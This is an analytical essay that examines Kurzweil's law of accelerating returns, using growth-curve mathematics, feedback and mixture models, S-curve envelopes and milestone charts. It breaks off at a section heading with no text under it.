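# Kurzweil's claim of exponential technological progress since prehistory, and whether many growth curves make one long trend

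## Kurzweil's claim and the kinds of growth curve it involves

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who developed early software for reading printed text and later worked on AI at Google. He is best known for claiming that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. On this view, the pace of invention has risen since people made the first tools, and regularly enough to project forward. Kurzweil extends the trend to about 2045, when he expects the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly.

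Few people dispute that computers improved exponentially for decades. It is harder to tell whether that growth and the similar curves people have drawn for other technologies are part of a single trend that began in prehistory.

### The law as Kurzweil states it

Kurzweil (2001) gave the fullest early statement of the claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay he put online in March of that year. He wrote that technological change advances "(at least) exponentially" and has done so since technology began, indeed since evolution began on Earth.

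Kurzweil argues that people use the better methods from one stage of progress to build the next, so the rate of progress rises, and with it the "returns" of the process, such as speed or value for money. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money and labour, which produces a second level of growth, in which the growth rate itself grows. Any one paradigm (Kurzweil's word for a single method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip) eventually reaches its limits. Engineers then switch to another, and growth continues. Critics point to species in a new habitat, like the rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run short. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process has nearly unbounded resources, because each stage supplies better tools for the next and a changing environment keeps supplying variety. He concedes that matter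 and energy set a limit, but in his models growth does not reach it this century.

Kurzweil measures the overall pace of progress by the paradigm shift rate, which is how often one method replaces another. The first technological steps (sharp edges, fire, the wheel) took tens of thousands of years. By 1000 CE a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He wrote that the rate was doubling about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000, compared with about 25 in the twentieth.

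Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress can be checked by starting in 2000 with one year of progress per year and doubling the pace every decade. If each decade is counted at its final pace, the ten decades total 20 + 40 + 80 and so on, or 20,460 years. Smooth compounding gives about 14,800, so 20,000 is on the high side, though Kurzweil adds that the acceleration is itself growing, which would raise the total. This difference matters much less than the assumption of ten doublings in a row, which multiply the pace by 1,024 under either method.

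In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) still claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress, but he lowered his estimate for the twentieth century to about 20 years of progress. He expected another 20 years' worth by 2014 and the same again in the seven years after that. He also distinguished two rates more clearly than before. The paradigm shift rate doubles every decade, while the power of information technologies doubles about every year, and his list of principles attributes the second level of growth to information technologies. Kurzweil (2012) still applied the law to both biological and technological evolution, with information technology as its most dramatic example.

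In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil introduces the law more narrowly: information technologies like computing get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He keeps the date of 2045 and the deep history, now in a scheme of six epochs that runs from the first atoms to a universe full of intelligence. His main evidence is still the growth of computing, but in 2001 he stressed that this growth was itself speeding up, while in 2024 he describes a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months on this line, and has grown about 11,200 times since 2005. Had the yearly doubling of the 2005 book continued for eighteen years, the gain would have been about 260,000 times. The two books may not measure quite the same thing, but taken at face value, these figures mean that the growth rate of computing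 fell by about a quarter over a period in which the speeding up he described in 2001 should have raised it.

### Three claims in one

The thesis contains at least three claims, and they can be true or false separately:

1. Single technologies improve exponentially. Engineers double the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, for example.
2. Successive paradigms keep the growth of one function exponential. Computing moves from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and the amount of it that a dollar buys goes on doubling.
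3. The overall rate of progress has risen along one curve since the first tools.

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, described a mechanism that leads from single technologies to a succession of paradigms. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the method matures. During the levelling off, research money moves to a successor, which by then usually works in some niche. For example, engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further and still maintain a vacuum, and around 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. The successor starts its own S-curve, and the overall exponential is a "cascade of S-curves". A single curve drawn along the tops of these S-curves is called an envelope curve.

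This mechanism does not guarantee the outcome. A technology's performance can keep doubling for thirty years and then reach a ceiling, with no successor or only one that improves more slowly. Even if computing did pass through five paradigms without a break, that would not show how fast people improved hand axes. The record in Kurzweil's essay starts with the calculating machines of the 1890 US census and covers less than a thousandth of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Adding more technologies does not fill this gap either. Fifty exponential curves with fifty doubling times, most of them starting after 1800, would describe fifty separate trends in mostly recent history. The overall pace of progress could also have increased since the Stone Age without any technology improving exponentially, if people kept opening up new fields and each field advanced by equal steps.

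The claim of one long curve also lacks a unit for technology as a whole, comparable to transistors per chip. Kurzweil says that order and complexity grow exponentially, and by order he means how well information fits a purpose. He sensibly points out that a better theory may increase order while making things simpler, which also suggests how hard order would be to quantify. So in practice the paradigm shift rate has to serve as the measure, and its meaning varies. In the 2004 text, a shift time is mostly the time an invention takes to evolve and spread: tens of thousands of years for stone tools, about a century for the printing press, and a few years for mobile phones. In the 2005 book, it is also the gap between one major event and the next. These quantities differ, because an invention can reach everybody in five years and have no successor for fifty.

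### Five kinds of growth

To follow the argument about deep history, readers need the exact meaning of "exponential", which in everyday speech means little more than "fast". They also need four other growth curves to compare it with.

Linear growth, y = a + bt, adds the same amount in every unit of time. Exponential growth, y = a·e^(rt), where r is the growth rate, adds the same percentage. Its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, is constant at 0.69/r. At 7 percent a year, a quantity of any size doubles in about ten years.

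Logistic growth, the S-curve, is nearly exponential at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling and m is the midpoint, at which y is half of K.

Hyperbolic growth follows the formula y = C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at a fixed date T. The quantity y doubles each time half of the remaining time before T passes, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

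Double exponential growth also speeds up, because its percentage rate grows exponentially. The formula is y = a·e^(b(e^(ct) − 1)), and the growth rate at time t is bc·e^(ct). The values soon become absurdly large but stay finite at every date.

Two kinds of graph help tell these curves apart. A semi-log plot has time on an ordinary scale and the quantity on a logarithmic one, so each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, and a power law (one quantity varying as a fixed power of the other) is a straight line on it. The examples below all start at 100 and reach 200 in year 10.

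| Growth | Example | Values in years 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | On a semi-log plot | On a log-log plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 10t | 100; 200; 300; 400; 500 | Rises and flattens | Flat at first, then close to a straight line |
| Logistic | 1000/(1 + 9·(4/9)^(t/10)) | 100; 200; 360; 559; 740 | Nearly straight while far below the ceiling, then bends to level | Flat, then rising, then level at the ceiling |
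| Exponential | 100·2^(t/10) | 100; 200; 400; 800; 1,600 | Straight line | Bends upward |
| Double exponential | 100·2^(2^(t/10) − 1) | 100; 200; 800; 12,800; 3,276,800 | Bends upward | Bends upward more steeply |
| Hyperbolic | 2000/(20 − t) | 100; 200; infinite in year 20 | Bends upward to a vertical wall | Straight line, if the time axis counts the years left before the fixed date |

After ten years nobody could tell which of the five processes was under way, but by year 20 their values range from 300 to infinity. Real data have noise and gaps, so telling the processes apart takes longer, and the two accelerating curves can be especially hard to separate before the very end. The condition in the last cell needs care because a logarithmic time axis has to count from some date, and the choice of date can make a line straight or curved. Kurzweil's chart of milestones is roughly straight on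 log-log axes that count back from the present, which is closer to the hyperbolic pattern than to the exponential one.

The semi-log plot also shows that an exponential curve has no "knee", though the phrase "knee of the curve" recurs in this literature. An exponential curve grows at the same percentage rate throughout, and the bend visible on an ordinary graph moves when the vertical scale changes. Kurzweil uses the phrase for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and in 2024 he put the start of the "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s.

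The same point tells against his explanation of why our ancestors expected no progress. Exponential trends existed a thousand years ago, he says, but were then so flat that they looked like no trend at all. With a doubling time of ten years, a medieval villager would have seen an eightfold improvement within three decades. It would have been eightfold on a very small base, granted, and Kurzweil's story of a pond whose lily pads go from under 1 percent cover to full cover in seven doublings shows that absolute size matters to what people notice. Still, eightfold is a lot to miss. The likelier reading is that growth in percentage terms really was much slower then. (The pond, incidentally, is an S-curve. The pads stop when the water is full.)

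### Why one constant rate cannot span deep history

On that reading, if some measure of technology had doubled every decade for 300,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, it would have doubled 30,000 times and grown by a factor with more than 9,000 digits. No property of any tool has improved that much. The idea also fails over a shorter span, since doubling every decade from 1000 CE to 2000 would still give 100 doublings, a gain of about 10^30.

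If the total gain is instead fixed at a millionfold, it takes about 20 doublings, which over 300,000 years means one every 15,000 years. At that rate, the whole twentieth century would have added less than half a percent. The figure of a million is arbitrary, but the result barely depends on it. A trillionfold gain takes about 40 doublings, which still leaves 7,500 years for each.

Kurzweil's shift times, though based on loose inputs, also do not halve at a constant rate. If they fell from 20,000 years for the earliest steps to 5 years around 2000, they shrank by a factor of 4,000, or about 12 halvings. Over 100,000 years, that averages one halving every 8,300 years or so, whereas he reports one per decade for the present. If we take his figure for 1000 CE as 150 years, about seven of the halvings came before that date, at roughly 14,000 years each, and about five came in the last millennium,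 at roughly 200 years each.

They do not fit the decade figure very well either. If shift times halve every decade and were 5 years in 2000, they were 160 years in 1950 and 5,120 years in 1900, and the 1900 figure is far longer than the "century or two" that Kurzweil gives for the Middle Ages. So the halving every decade can have started only around the middle of the twentieth century. But then shift times in 1950 were about the same as in 1000, which conflicts with his claim that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it. The conflict probably arises because the rate of progress and the length of a paradigm shift are different measurements, although the essay equates them when it says that the rate doubles every decade, "that is", shift times halve.

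If there is one long curve, its doubling time must have shrunk enormously. That rules out ordinary exponential growth and leaves only two of the curves above, the hyperbolic and the double exponential. Kurzweil partly acknowledges this. The "(at least)" in his formula allows for faster growth, and in 2001 he wrote that the rate of acceleration was growing exponentially too. He rejects hyperbolic growth, at least as a forecast. He uses y = 1/x to explain what a mathematical singularity is, but insists that growth rates in the real one will stay finite, and in 2024 he repeats that exponential growth does not imply infinity. That leaves double exponential growth, but his equations for it describe computing in the twentieth century, and the extra money that drives their second level of growth comes from a modern industry. Calling the growth "exponential" does not establish whether anything comparable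 was at work among people who chipped stone.

### Readings of history in the dispute about AI

Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's department of government, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that much of the present debate about AI rests on assumptions of this kind. They examine the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society. They divide the parties into transformationalists and skeptics and find that technical knowledge explains less of the split than one might expect. The camps differ mainly in their answers to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological development will keep accelerating, hold steady or stagnate.

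Kurzweil is for them the most ambitious defender of the strong transformationalist position, which treats the outcome as inevitable and not merely likely. A law that reaches back to the beginning of the universe does a lot of work there. His main opponent in their account is Theodore Modis, a physicist whose data on milestones Kurzweil used. Modis holds that the supposed exponential is the middle stretch of an S-curve. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Fisher and Severini are no kinder to the S-curve than to the exponential: in 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72 percent, whereas about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. (Modis had admitted that the forecast was only notional.)

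They reduce the question of trajectory to whether innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up. The result is the exponential progress Kurzweil claims if they do, and stagnation if they don't. As evidence for stagnation, they cite work by Nicholas Bloom and other economists suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

They write that the available answers to all three questions are "not liable to scientific proof". That is fair for a forecast about 2045 but goes too far for the past, since one can measure whether a given technology's doubling time held constant, and arithmetic alone rules out a single constant rate since the first tools. What remains open to interpretation is mostly what to count as progress before anyone kept records.

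## How several growth processes combine into one curve

If the growth rate of technology as a whole has risen since prehistory, there are several possible explanations. People may learn faster the more they already know. Or slow and fast processes may have run side by side, each growing at its own steady rate, until the fast ones came to make up most of the total. In Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, each technology stalls and a better one replaces it. All of these can look alike on a graph with a few dozen points, but they imply quite different things about the Stone Age and the next century.

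### Feedback from knowledge to knowledge

Let A be the stock of knowledge, and suppose that it grows as

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a positive constant and p measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1), and everything depends on whether p is below, at or above 1.

- With p below 1, the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates, and A ends up growing like a power of time, t^(1/(1 − p)). This is polynomial growth. At p = 0 it is a straight line, and at p = 1/2 knowledge grows with the square of time.
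- With p = 1, the growth rate is k however large A becomes, so growth is exponential.
- With p above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A becomes infinite at a finite date T. At p = 2 the solution is the hyperbola C/(T − t), and other values above 1 give other powers of 1/(T − t), which this literature also tends to call hyperbolic.

Even a small departure from p = 1 greatly changes growth in the long run. Suppose three stocks of knowledge all start out growing by 1 percent a year, with p at 0.9, 1 and 1.1. After a century they have grown 2.59-fold, 2.72-fold and 2.87-fold, and no record of inventions is precise enough to distinguish those figures. After a thousand years the first has grown about 1,000-fold, the second has grown about 22,000-fold, and the third has become infinite.

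Some economists allow only p = 1 because, as Sandberg explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, values above 1 lead to infinite knowledge in the future, and values below 1 require knowledge to have started from nothing at a definite date in the past. He finds this too strict, since a model need not hold for all time and an infinity may only mark the point near which other factors take over. That seems right. A hyperbola could describe thousands of years of history quite well and still fail in the last few decades before the date at which it becomes infinite.

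Values of p above 1 can also arise from a combination of ordinary growth processes, without ideas having any unusual property. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, uses a model in which technology grows in proportion both to itself and to the number of people, while the population grows towards the number that technology can feed. Once the population keeps pace, it is proportional to technology, so technology grows in proportion to its own square (p = 2).

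There are also reasons to expect weaker feedback. Sandberg mentions Rescher's law, which says that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the total investment in science. If budgets rose exponentially, the number of major findings would then grow only linearly.

### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's 2001 essay includes a model of this kind, in which V is the computing power that a unit of money buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to design computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c1·W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c2·V. So dW/dt = c1·c2·W, which is the feedback equation with p = 1. He calls the first assumption conservative because better circuit design and better chip wiring multiply each other's effects.

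An ordinary exponential did not match his data, in which the doubling time of computing power per dollar fell from three years to two and then to one. So he added spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially at its own constant rate, and made knowledge accumulate in proportion to spending times computing power: dW/dt = c2·N·V. In the copy of the essay on his website, the solution has the form

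V = a·(b^(ct))^(dt)

and he calls it a double exponential. It is not one, as a line of algebra shows. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals a·b^(cd·t²), with t squared in the exponent. Its growth rate is proportional to t. It doubles between year 50 and year 100 and then takes until year 200 to double again, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential doubles at equal intervals. The expression does not solve his equation either. (A misprint is possible, but the same brackets appear in three successive lines.)

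His assumptions do lead to a double exponential. With n for the growth rate of spending and k for the product of the other constants, the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(nt)·W. Dividing by W and integrating gives

ln W = (k/n)(e^(nt) − 1) + ln W(0)

where W(0) is knowledge at the start. Kurzweil reached the same result, apart from the way he writes the constant, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. The formula that he fitted to twentieth-century computers is also a genuine double exponential in both texts. The slip therefore affects the 2001 derivation and leaves his curve as it was.

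Kurzweil's curve sets the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys equal to 10^(6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). This implies doubling times of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, so the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. The model makes the growth rate proportional to spending on computing, so spending must also have risen only 3.4-fold per century. The 2005 appendix puts spending at about a trillion dollars a year, which would imply roughly $280 billion a year in 1900, when computing meant mechanical and electromechanical calculators. Real spending must have grown far more than that, so each extra dollar must have raised the growth rate much less than the model assumes. Adding diminishing returns to spending could repair the model, but would require another constant that nobody has measured.

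The same formula is almost flat when extended into the past. It gives a doubling time of about 250,000 years in 1000 CE, and a total improvement of about 0.02 percent from the beginning of time to that date. Kurzweil offered the formula for computing in the twentieth century, so it would be unfair to hold him to it for the Middle Ages. But his long curve has to be something like a double exponential if it is not to reach infinity at a finite date, and a double exponential that matches modern computing allows almost no progress in prehistory. One that allowed more would need different constants, and he gives no reason why the same process should have them.

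Sandberg's main objection is to the assumption that spending grows at its own fixed rate, since knowledge presumably makes the economy richer. Kurzweil's verbal law also requires spending to depend on knowledge, because under it a more cost-effective technology attracts more resources. If spending rises with any positive power q of knowledge W, the equation becomes dW/dt ∝ W^(1 + q). The exponent p is then above 1, so W becomes infinite at a finite date. The verbal law is thus closer to hyperbolic growth than Kurzweil's equations are.

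Kurzweil did consider this case. In the appendix he works through dW/dt = W^a with a above 1, finds the singularity and rejects it, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy and because the data match a double exponential. His first reason rules out reaching infinity, but not following the curve before that point. He also proposes a weaker feedback. He argues that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, which suggests dW/dt = W + W·ln W. Sandberg gives the exact solution starting from W = 1 as exp(e^t − 1), which is also a double exponential and stays finite. But squaring the logarithm changes the solution to exp(tan t), which becomes infinite before t reaches 1.6. Historical data will not settle whether growth stays finite if the answer depends on the exponent of a logarithm.

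### Steady processes that add up to an accelerating total

Feedback is not the only way to get a rising growth rate. Suppose that several quantities each grow at a constant rate r_i, and add them up. The growth rate of the total, g, is the average of the separate rates, each weighted by its share s_i of the total:

g = Σ s_i·r_i

The shares change, because anything that grows faster than the total gains share, at the speed s_i·(r_i − g). If one puts this into the derivative of g, the result is

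dg/dt = Σ s_i·(r_i − g)²

which is the variance of the rates, again weighted by share. A variance cannot be negative. So the growth rate of the total always rises unless all the rates are equal, and the more they differ, the faster it rises.

As an example, let 1,000 units grow by 0.1 percent a year and a single unit by 1 percent a year, both compounding continuously.

| Year | Slow process | Fast process | Fast process's share | Growth of the total per year |
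|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 500 | 1,649 | 148 | 8% | 0.17% |
| 768 | 2,155 | 2,165 | 50% | 0.55% |
| 1,000 | 2,718 | 22,026 | 89% | 0.90% |
| 1,500 | 4,482 | 3,269,017 | 99.9% | 1.00% |

Neither process sped up or affected the other, yet growth in their total sped up ninefold in a millennium, mostly in the last few centuries. A historian who had only the total might well look, mistakenly, for a revolution around year 700.

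If the separate growth rates also change, the change in the overall growth rate equals their variance plus their average change. In demography, Vaupel and Canudas-Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, prove a general formula that divides the change in any population average into a direct part and a part due to the changing mix. They apply it to the growth rate of the world's population, among other examples. A rising growth rate in an overall index of technology is therefore not evidence of feedback until someone has examined the components and subtracted the effect of the changing mix.

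A mixture of a very large number of exponential processes can even produce an exact hyperbola. This happens if the starting amount falls off exponentially with the growth rate, so that the amount growing at rate r is proportional to e^(−Tr). After t years, each part has grown by the factor e^(rt), so the amount at rate r is proportional to e^(−(T − t)r). Adding up over all rates from zero to infinity gives a total proportional to 1/(T − t). With an average starting rate of 1 percent a year, T is 100 years. So a series that follows a hyperbola exactly need not come from a process with p = 2, or from any interaction.

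The hyperbola becomes infinite because the tail of the distribution contains minute amounts growing at every rate, however high. With a finite set of processes, the growth rate of the total approaches that of the fastest process but never exceeds it. If one cuts off the same distribution at 10 percent a year, the total grows by 1.9 percent in year 50, compared with 2.0 percent on the hyperbola, and by 3.4 percent in year 80, compared with 5 percent. In year 100, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, the total is growing by 5 percent. The early part of the series shows almost no sign of this difference.

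Mixing probably explains some of the acceleration in records that span a few centuries, since technologies improve at very different rates. It is a weaker explanation for the whole of prehistory. A process that grows by 1 percent a year and amounts to one unit today would have amounted to about 10^−43 units ten thousand years ago, which is too small for any real technology. The fast processes must therefore have begun at particular dates, whether with farming, science or the steam engine. If new processes can begin along the way, the long curve reflects when they began, much as Robin Hanson's model of world output is a succession of steady growth modes.

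### When S-curves make an exponential

Kurzweil writes that a paradigm shift "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential". Whether it does depends on how much each new paradigm raises the ceiling and how long after the previous one it arrives.

If a new technology arrives every D years, each with a ceiling q times the one before, and all the S-curves have the same shape and duration, then the sum of the curves grows by a factor of q every D years. It follows an exponential with a regular ripple, and its doubling time is D·ln 2/ln q. If ceilings rise tenfold every 20 years, the sum doubles about every 6 years; if the tenfold rise takes 30 years, it doubles about every 9. Each technology must also improve faster in its early years than the sum does, which in the 20-year case means faster than a continuous rate of 11.5 percent a year. Otherwise technologies still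 far in the future would already contribute more to the sum than the current one, because their ceilings are so much higher.

This result is exponential only because the ratio between successive ceilings and the interval between curves are both constant. If each ceiling instead exceeds the last by a fixed amount, the ceilings lie on a straight line and the sum of the curves grows only with the square of time. If ceilings rise tenfold but the intervals lengthen, growth is slower than exponential. If the intervals shrink by a quarter each time, from 20 years to 15 and then to 11.25, infinitely many successors fit into 80 years and the envelope is hyperbolic. Heylighen mentions a model of this last type, Coren's "logistic escalation", in which ever shorter and steeper S-curves end in a singularity. Sandberg summarises 1975 work by Meyer and Vallée, who saw a similar pattern in power, speed and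 typesetting, where single technologies followed logistic curves and the envelope was probably hyperbolic.

Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, skips these conditions when estimating how long an alien civilisation would stay detectable from Earth. Citing Kurzweil, he describes the civilisation's whole technology by one variable that grows exponentially. He accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but argues that a civilisation's overall capability is approximately "a superposition of many overlapping S-curves". This does not justify the exponential, because a superposition of S-curves can have almost any rising shape. His own figures also fit a single exponential badly, since the doubling time falls from about 100 years before industry to 25 years in the late twentieth century and 5 years in the early AI era. Garrett acknowledges that the rate may vary and treats his formula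 as a first approximation, which may be good enough for his purpose but not for showing that one law has governed technology since the first tools.

The envelope also summarises successors that have already arrived. It adds no information about the next one beyond what is in the record of the earlier ones or the physics of the candidates. A model of city growth in Sandberg's survey illustrates this. The city enjoys increasing returns, but it runs into a resource limit and would collapse unless an innovation raised the limit. Each innovation must come sooner than the last, and the required pace eventually becomes infinite. The smooth curve in that model therefore continues only if inventors keep up with the required pace.

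Kurzweil replies that the handover has already happened at least four times in computing, and that in 2001 he could name candidates for the next one, starting with three-dimensional circuits. The record is some evidence, though weaker than a smooth curve suggests. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of another success from past trials alone, gives 5 in 6 for the next handover after four out of four, and 1 in 2 for the next five in a row. Even these estimates may be too high, because people chose computing as the example after its growth had continued. The candidates are better evidence, since an engineer can estimate a device's ceiling before anyone sells it. But they support a forecast of only one or two more handovers in computing, and they are not evidence of how often successors appeared in the Palaeolithic.

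### Whether the envelope itself levels off

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) rejects the idea that S-curves can follow one another endlessly. He argues that chains of S-curves have a fractal structure, in which the small curves fit inside a larger S-curve that reaches its own ceiling. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which took three centuries and came in four phases, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves.

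Modis adds a rule for estimating how far the large curve has progressed. In his construction, the small S-curves last longest when the large one is at 50 percent of its ceiling and are shorter towards both ends. At 80 percent they last about 0.4 times as long as at the middle, and at 87 percent about 0.3 times. A worker who loads computers onto trucks and sees the names on the boxes change three times as often as before could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Modis applied the rule to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest, the next version lasted 57 percent as long, and he expected 53 percent for the one after that, which put the technology between 69 and 80 percent of the way to its ceiling.

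Modis interprets shortening intervals between technologies as a sign of exhaustion, while Kurzweil interprets them as acceleration. The intervals shorten in both models, so a list of dates cannot show which is right. Measuring how much each technology improves performance could, because near Modis's ceiling each new technology adds less than the one before, while on Kurzweil's curve each multiplies performance again. Modis's rule cannot be used to test his view either, because he calculated it from an S-shaped envelope.

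Modis's argument about how much growth remains has a similar weakness. An exponential runs about 15 percent above the matching S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, and he says nobody can confuse the two by then. From this and from cases such as American oil production, he infers that a trend at its supposed "knee" can grow at most 14-fold. But that limit holds only if the process has already reached at least 7 percent of its ceiling, and a process at a millionth of its ceiling also looks exponential. Modis answers that growth below a tenth of its final size cannot affect society seriously. It's hard to see why, since a technology's effect depends on what it can do now rather than on how far it is from a future maximum.

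The early part of an S-curve reveals little about its ceiling, as his figures for world population show. When he fits a curve to the twentieth century alone, it stays below 10 billion people on a graph running to 2100. Changing only the period, to the two thousand years since the birth of Christ, gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, more than a hundred times that of the first curve. He gives the larger figure an uncertainty of up to 75 percent and does not treat it as a serious forecast.

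LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, tries to combine the two positions. He uses the equation

y' = k[y(1 − y)]²

where y is the fraction of the total growth already achieved. While y is small, this is nearly y' = ky², the feedback equation with p = 2, so growth starts out hyperbolic. As y approaches 1, it levels off. The percentage growth rate is k·y·(1 − y)², and setting its derivative to zero shows that it peaks when a third of the growth is complete. In an ordinary logistic curve, the percentage rate falls from the very beginning. LePoire's equation is therefore the better choice for anyone who believes both that technology has sped up for a long time and that it will slow down.

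LePoire applies it to history on several levels. He divides history into three great phases, life, human beings and civilisation, which began roughly 5 billion, 5 million and 5 thousand years ago. Each phase contains about six smaller transitions, each about a third as long as the one before, so they shorten about 1,000-fold over a whole phase. Every date in the scheme is 5 or 15 times a power of ten, so much of the regular spacing comes from rounding, and LePoire presents the scheme only as a possible way to organise events. His worked example is physics. Its subfields followed S-curves, and the field as a whole passed its midpoint in the 1920s. On that basis, string theory would be half complete in 2030 and 80 percent complete in 2090. He admits that the reason for six or seven stages is unknown and that the pattern may not continue.

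Heylighen doubts that the chain has a regular structure. In a regular chain, each innovation would take off only after its predecessor had saturated. People may ignore alternatives to a dominant paradigm until it runs out, but most innovations are smaller, and they overlap, compete and depend on one another. They also spread at different speeds. The web and the mobile phone appeared at about the same time, but outside the United States the phone spread much faster because it cost less and was easier to use. He therefore expects irregular fluctuations of all sizes around a curve that rises faster than exponentially. He finds a regular sequence more plausible for earlier centuries, when few inventions were spreading at once.

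In Heylighen's account, the S-curves contribute little to the long trend, which comes from feedback: better means of communication help people innovate, and their innovations improve communication. This is arguably more coherent than deriving the trend from the S-curves alone. A chain of S-curves describes how growth gets past a particular limit, but unless some other process keeps raising the limits, the chain as a whole need not be exponential, hyperbolic or S-shaped.

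### Adding up unlike technologies

All the sums so far treat the parts as substitutes, meaning that more of one makes up for less of another. Two ways of generating electricity are close substitutes, and the faster-growing one eventually supplies nearly all the electricity. But many technologies are complements, which are needed together. A chip that is a thousand times faster does not make wheat ripen sooner, and a society that needs both bread and computing can't make up for a shortage of bread with more computing.

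Economists often cover both cases with a single formula, which for two technologies is

Y = (w1·y1^ρ + w2·y2^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights w1 and w2 set how much each technology counts, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches zero it becomes a weighted geometric mean, if the weights add up to 1. When ρ is negative the technologies are complements, and as ρ approaches negative infinity the result depends only on the weaker one.

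The variance result carries over with one change. The growth rate of Y is again an average of the separate rates, now weighted by each term's share of the sum in brackets, and it changes at ρ times the variance. The sign of ρ therefore decides whether the total speeds up or slows down. Here is what happens to two technologies that start out equal, with equal weights, and grow by 0.1 and 1 percent a year:

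| How the two combine | Growth at the start | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (ρ = 1) | 0.55% | 0.74% | 0.99% |
| Geometric mean (ρ near 0) | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Complements (ρ = −1) | 0.55% | 0.36% | 0.11% |

The same two technologies can produce accelerating, steady or slowing growth, depending only on how one combines them. If they are substitutes, the faster-growing one comes to dominate, while if they are complements, the slower one holds back overall growth. Sandberg reports that Hanson fit world output better with a formula of this type than with a plain sum of exponentials.

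Economists can use prices to add the output of wheat and computing. Measures of technical performance, such as transistors per chip, lumens per watt and kilometres per hour, have no common unit, so adding them requires someone to assign weights. Changing a measure's unit changes its weight in the sum, even though the technology is the same and neither unit is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 units and 1 unit, measuring the fast process in units a thousand times smaller makes it start level with the slow one. It then takes over on the first day instead of in the middle of the period, 768 years earlier. Units a thousand times larger would delay the takeover by 768 years.

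A geometric mean avoids the problem with units, because changing a unit multiplies the whole index by a constant and doesn't affect its growth rate. But the growth rate depends on how many technologies of each kind the author includes. An index with fifty measures of electronics and one of farming will grow at nearly the rate of electronics. Weighting technologies by what people spend on them is less arbitrary, and it can reverse the impression that performance figures give. If the price of computing falls faster than people buy more of it, computing's share of spending shrinks, and its rapid progress counts for less and less in the index. However, records of prices and spending cover only a small fraction of the time since the first tools. For most of prehistory, anyone who draws a single curve has to choose the weights, which determine much of its shape.

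## Lists of milestones from prehistory to the present

One way to avoid choosing weights is to count major events equally. If stone tools, farming, printing and the transistor followed one another at ever shorter intervals, then progress sped up, whatever unit is used to measure it. Kurzweil's evidence for the time before 1890 consists mostly of such milestone lists, which run from the origin of life, or even of the galaxy, to the computer.

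### How the countdown chart works

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calls his chart of these events "Countdown to Singularity". Each point's horizontal position shows how long ago an event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both scales are logarithmic. On one of the lists Kurzweil used, writing and the wheel are 4,907 years old and the Greek city states 2,437, so the point for writing and the wheel is at an age of 4,907 years and a height of 2,470. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades, and the points stay close to a straight line.

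The book has several versions of the chart. One combines fifteen lists of key events, and another uses a single list that Modis compiled. Korotayev (2018) calls the source of a third "entirely obscure" in a re-analysis titled *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Korotayev is a Moscow scholar of big history, which studies the past from the Big Bang onwards as one story.

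The line has a slope of 1, so the gap between one event and the next is always the same fraction of the first event's age. If that fraction is half, an event 100,000 years ago was followed by another 50,000 years later, and an event 100 years ago was followed by another 50 years later. The scales also make large dating errors hard to see. On an axis that covers nine or ten powers of ten, an error of a factor of two in a date moves the point by only about a thirtieth of the axis's length.

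### Thirteen lists merged into one

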